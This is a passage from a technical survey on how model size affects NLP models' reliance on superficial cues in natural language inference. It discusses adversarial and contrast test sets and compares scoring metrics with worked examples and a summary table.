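The gap between models looks larger when measured by consistency than by accuracy. Suppose a small model has a 90% chance of getting each example right, a large one has a 95% chance, and errors are independent. With five examples per set, their consistency is 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% and 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 77%. The large model's lead grows from 5 points to 18, although neither model relies on any cue.

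Kaushik and colleagues' counterfactually augmented version of SNLI works the same way. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) notes that the makers of contrast sets deliberately wrote them without feedback from a model, because examples chosen to fool one model may be biased towards that model's weaknesses.

Results on edited examples give only a rough idea of the effect of model size. GPT-3 lost less accuracy than RoBERTa-base on the contrast set that Si and colleagues used, but GPT-3 was prompted and RoBERTa-base was fine-tuned. RoBERTa-large scored higher on edited NLI pairs (84.7%) than RoBERTa-base (73%), but the scores come from two studies with different edits, and only RoBERTa-large had been trained on edited pairs.

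Random premise swaps and hard subsets both test reliance on the hypothesis, but they suggest opposite conclusions. In the swaps by Elazar and colleagues, the larger model was less responsive in five of six families. One reason for the disagreement may be that the swap leaves out the examples a model labels neutral, while a hard subset includes them. A swapped premise is also about a different topic, so a model only has to detect that the two sentences are unrelated.

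### Tests built against one model

Adversarial NLI puts the models that its annotators were trying to fool at a disadvantage. A RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 47.6% on the first round, which targeted BERT-large. On the next two rounds, which targeted RoBERTa models, it scored only 25.4% and 22.1%, both below the 33% expected from guessing.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 encoders with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, about half were at chance on the first round of Adversarial NLI, and the stronger models were well above it. On the later rounds, most were at chance, only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large was clearly below chance. A plot of accuracy against size would show a dip at RoBERTa-large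 that comes from how Nie and colleagues collected Adversarial NLI.

To study this more systematically, Phang and colleagues filtered the MultiNLI and SNLI validation sets with AFLite, using each of the 18 encoders in turn as the target. Unlike Le Bras and colleagues, they left the training data for the tested models unfiltered. Three of their results matter for comparisons by size:

- A model usually dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model.
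- When the filter used the strongest DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90%. The scores were so close together that the ranking was largely noise.
- The weakest models did slightly better on sets filtered with stronger models. Phang and colleagues suggest that a weak filter keeps examples that go against simple heuristics, which a weak model gets wrong more often than by guessing.

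Filtering with a small model tends to make small models look bad, while filtering with a large one can hide the difference between model sizes. FastText, which is used to define the usual hard subsets, is one of the weaker filters.

Adversarial NLI is a fairer test for comparing decoders with one another, because they are not closely related to BERT or RoBERTa. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters before instruction tuning. Accuracy rose with size on the third round of Adversarial NLI, and also on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS. The three models were trained on the same amount of text, which makes this one of the better controlled comparisons among decoders. All three needed at least one solved example in the prompt to do reasonably well, and even the largest scored below 70% on Adversarial NLI.

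Madaan and colleagues also trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The larger model overtook a fine-tuned BERT on Adversarial NLI after about 500 billion tokens. The smaller one was still no better than chance on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS when training ended. Test questions in the training text don't seem to explain the scores, since removing test examples that shared word sequences with that text made almost no difference.

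Higher accuracy on Adversarial NLI doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies less on cues. The test's hypotheses also contain some cues, and a larger decoder may be better at following difficult passages.

### One set of results, three trends

Even with the same test and models, the direction of the trend can depend on the score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model gets 95% of the easy examples and 70% of the hard ones right, and a large model gets 97% and 80%. The accuracy gap between easy and hard examples shrinks from 25 points to 17, so the large model seems to rely less on the cues. But the error rate on hard examples rises from 6 times the error rate on easy ones to about 6.7 times, so by that score the large model seems to rely on them more.

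| Score | Base | Large | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard examples | 70% | 80% | better |
| Easy accuracy minus hard accuracy | 25 points | 17 points | less reliance |
| Hard errors divided by easy errors | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7 | slightly more reliance |
| Odds of being right on easy examples divided by odds on hard ones | 19 ÷ 2.33 = 8.1 | 32.3 ÷ 4 = 8.1 | no change |

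The large model makes 40% fewer errors than the small one on easy examples but only a third fewer on hard ones, so the ratio of the hard error rate to the easy error rate grows even though the gap between them shrinks.

Which score is right depends on how cues cause errors. Suppose that a model follows the cue on a share *f* of the examples and reads both sentences on the rest, where it has accuracy *A*. If the cue is always right on easy examples and always wrong on hard ones, then

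$$\text{easy} = f + (1-f)A, \qquad \text{hard} = (1-f)A, \qquad \text{easy} - \text{hard} = f$$

Under these assumptions, the gap equals the share of examples on which the model follows the cue. It falls from 25% to 17%, and *A* rises from 93% to 96%. But hard examples may also be more difficult for a model that ignores cues, and that model's gap would then shrink as it improved in general. The ratio of errors helps check for this, as it does with MultiNLI's worst group.

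The ratio also has a weakness, because doubtful labels can raise it. Phang and colleagues found that their filters selected examples on which annotators disagreed, and that stronger filters did this more. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the 405-billion-parameter Llama's errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. Suppose that such labels add ten points to both models' error rates on the hard examples in the invented example, and one point on the easy ones. Without those errors, the error rates are 20% and 4% for the base model and 10% and 2% for the large model. The ratio is then 5 for both, so the apparent increase from 6 to 6.7 disappears.

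The real scores on hard subsets show the same ambiguity. On SNLI, the accuracy gap between easy and hard examples falls from 21 points for ESIM to about 12 for DeBERTa, but errors remain about four times as common on hard examples as on easy ones, and the odds ratio stays at about 5. DeBERTa may rely less on the hypothesis, or it may just be better at the task. On MultiNLI, all three measures fall from BERT-tiny to BERT-base, the gap from about 36 to 15 points, the error ratio from 3.4 to 2.8, and the odds ratio from about 6 to 3.4. This is good evidence that BERT-tiny relies more on cues than BERT-base does, but BERT-tiny is extremely small.

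The choice of score also affects comparisons between datasets. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) trained RoBERTa with prompts and compared its accuracy on examples with and without superficial cues. The difference was 31 points on MultiNLI (69.5% against 38.6%) and 15 on SNLI (82.2% against 67.1%), which suggests that the model relied on cues twice as much on MultiNLI. But its error rate was about twice as high without cues on both datasets.

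### The cases side by side

The table lists the main comparisons by size, including those from earlier sections. In the last column, "yes" means the models had the same pretraining text or the same amount of it. "Partly" means the researchers compared sizes within one or more families, but other parts of the training may have differed. "No" means the comparison mixes different kinds of model.

| Cue | Test | Size range | Score | Trend with size | Size separated from pretraining data? |
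|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis wording | classifier trained without premises | 110 to 780 million | accuracy | flat | no |
| Hypothesis wording | SNLI hard subset | pre-BERT models to 184 million | gap; ratio of errors | gap shrinks; ratio unchanged | no |
| Hypothesis wording | MultiNLI hard subset | 4.4 to 110 million | gap; ratio of errors | both shrink | partly |
| Hypothesis wording | random premise swap | base and large encoders | share of answers changed | less responsive in five of six families | partly |
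| Hypothesis wording | uninformative premise | one RoBERTa | accuracy against original label | sizes not compared | – |
| Negation | MultiNLI's worst group | 2-layer BERT to DeBERTa-large | worst-group accuracy; ratio to average error | accuracy rises; ratio unchanged from BERT-base up | partly |
| Negation | phrase "and false is not true" | base and large encoders | accuracy lost | smaller loss for BERT, no clear change for RoBERTa and XLNet | partly |
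| Negation | negated multiple-choice questions | four families of decoders | accuracy | worse, U-shaped or better, depending on the prompt | partly |
| Negation | negated questions the model can answer without the negation | Gemma 3, 4 to 27 billion | share of answers changed | better | partly |
| Word overlap | HANS after fine-tuning | 4.4 to 355 million | accuracy | flat, then better | yes for BERT-base and BERT-large |
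| Word overlap | HANS with counterexamples deleted from training | base and large encoders | accuracy | slight advantage for the largest | partly |
| Word overlap | PAWS paraphrases | base and large encoders | accuracy | no reliable change | partly |
| Word overlap | HANS with three examples in the prompt | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | accuracy on non-entailed pairs | much worse | partly |
| Memorised facts | random premises | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | difference in "entailment" answers | slightly less reliance, but not with step-by-step reasoning | partly |
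| Trigger in the prompt | reviews and social media posts | OPT, 1.3 to 13 billion | share of answers that follow the trigger | flat for a sentence, higher only at 13 billion for a word | partly |
| Mixed | Adversarial NLI, round 3 | Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion | accuracy | better | yes, for the amount of text |
| Mixed | contrast set of yes-or-no questions | RoBERTa-base and GPT-3 | accuracy after edits | better | no |
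| Unnamed | training against a weak model | main model always BERT-base | accuracy on HANS | sizes not compared | – |
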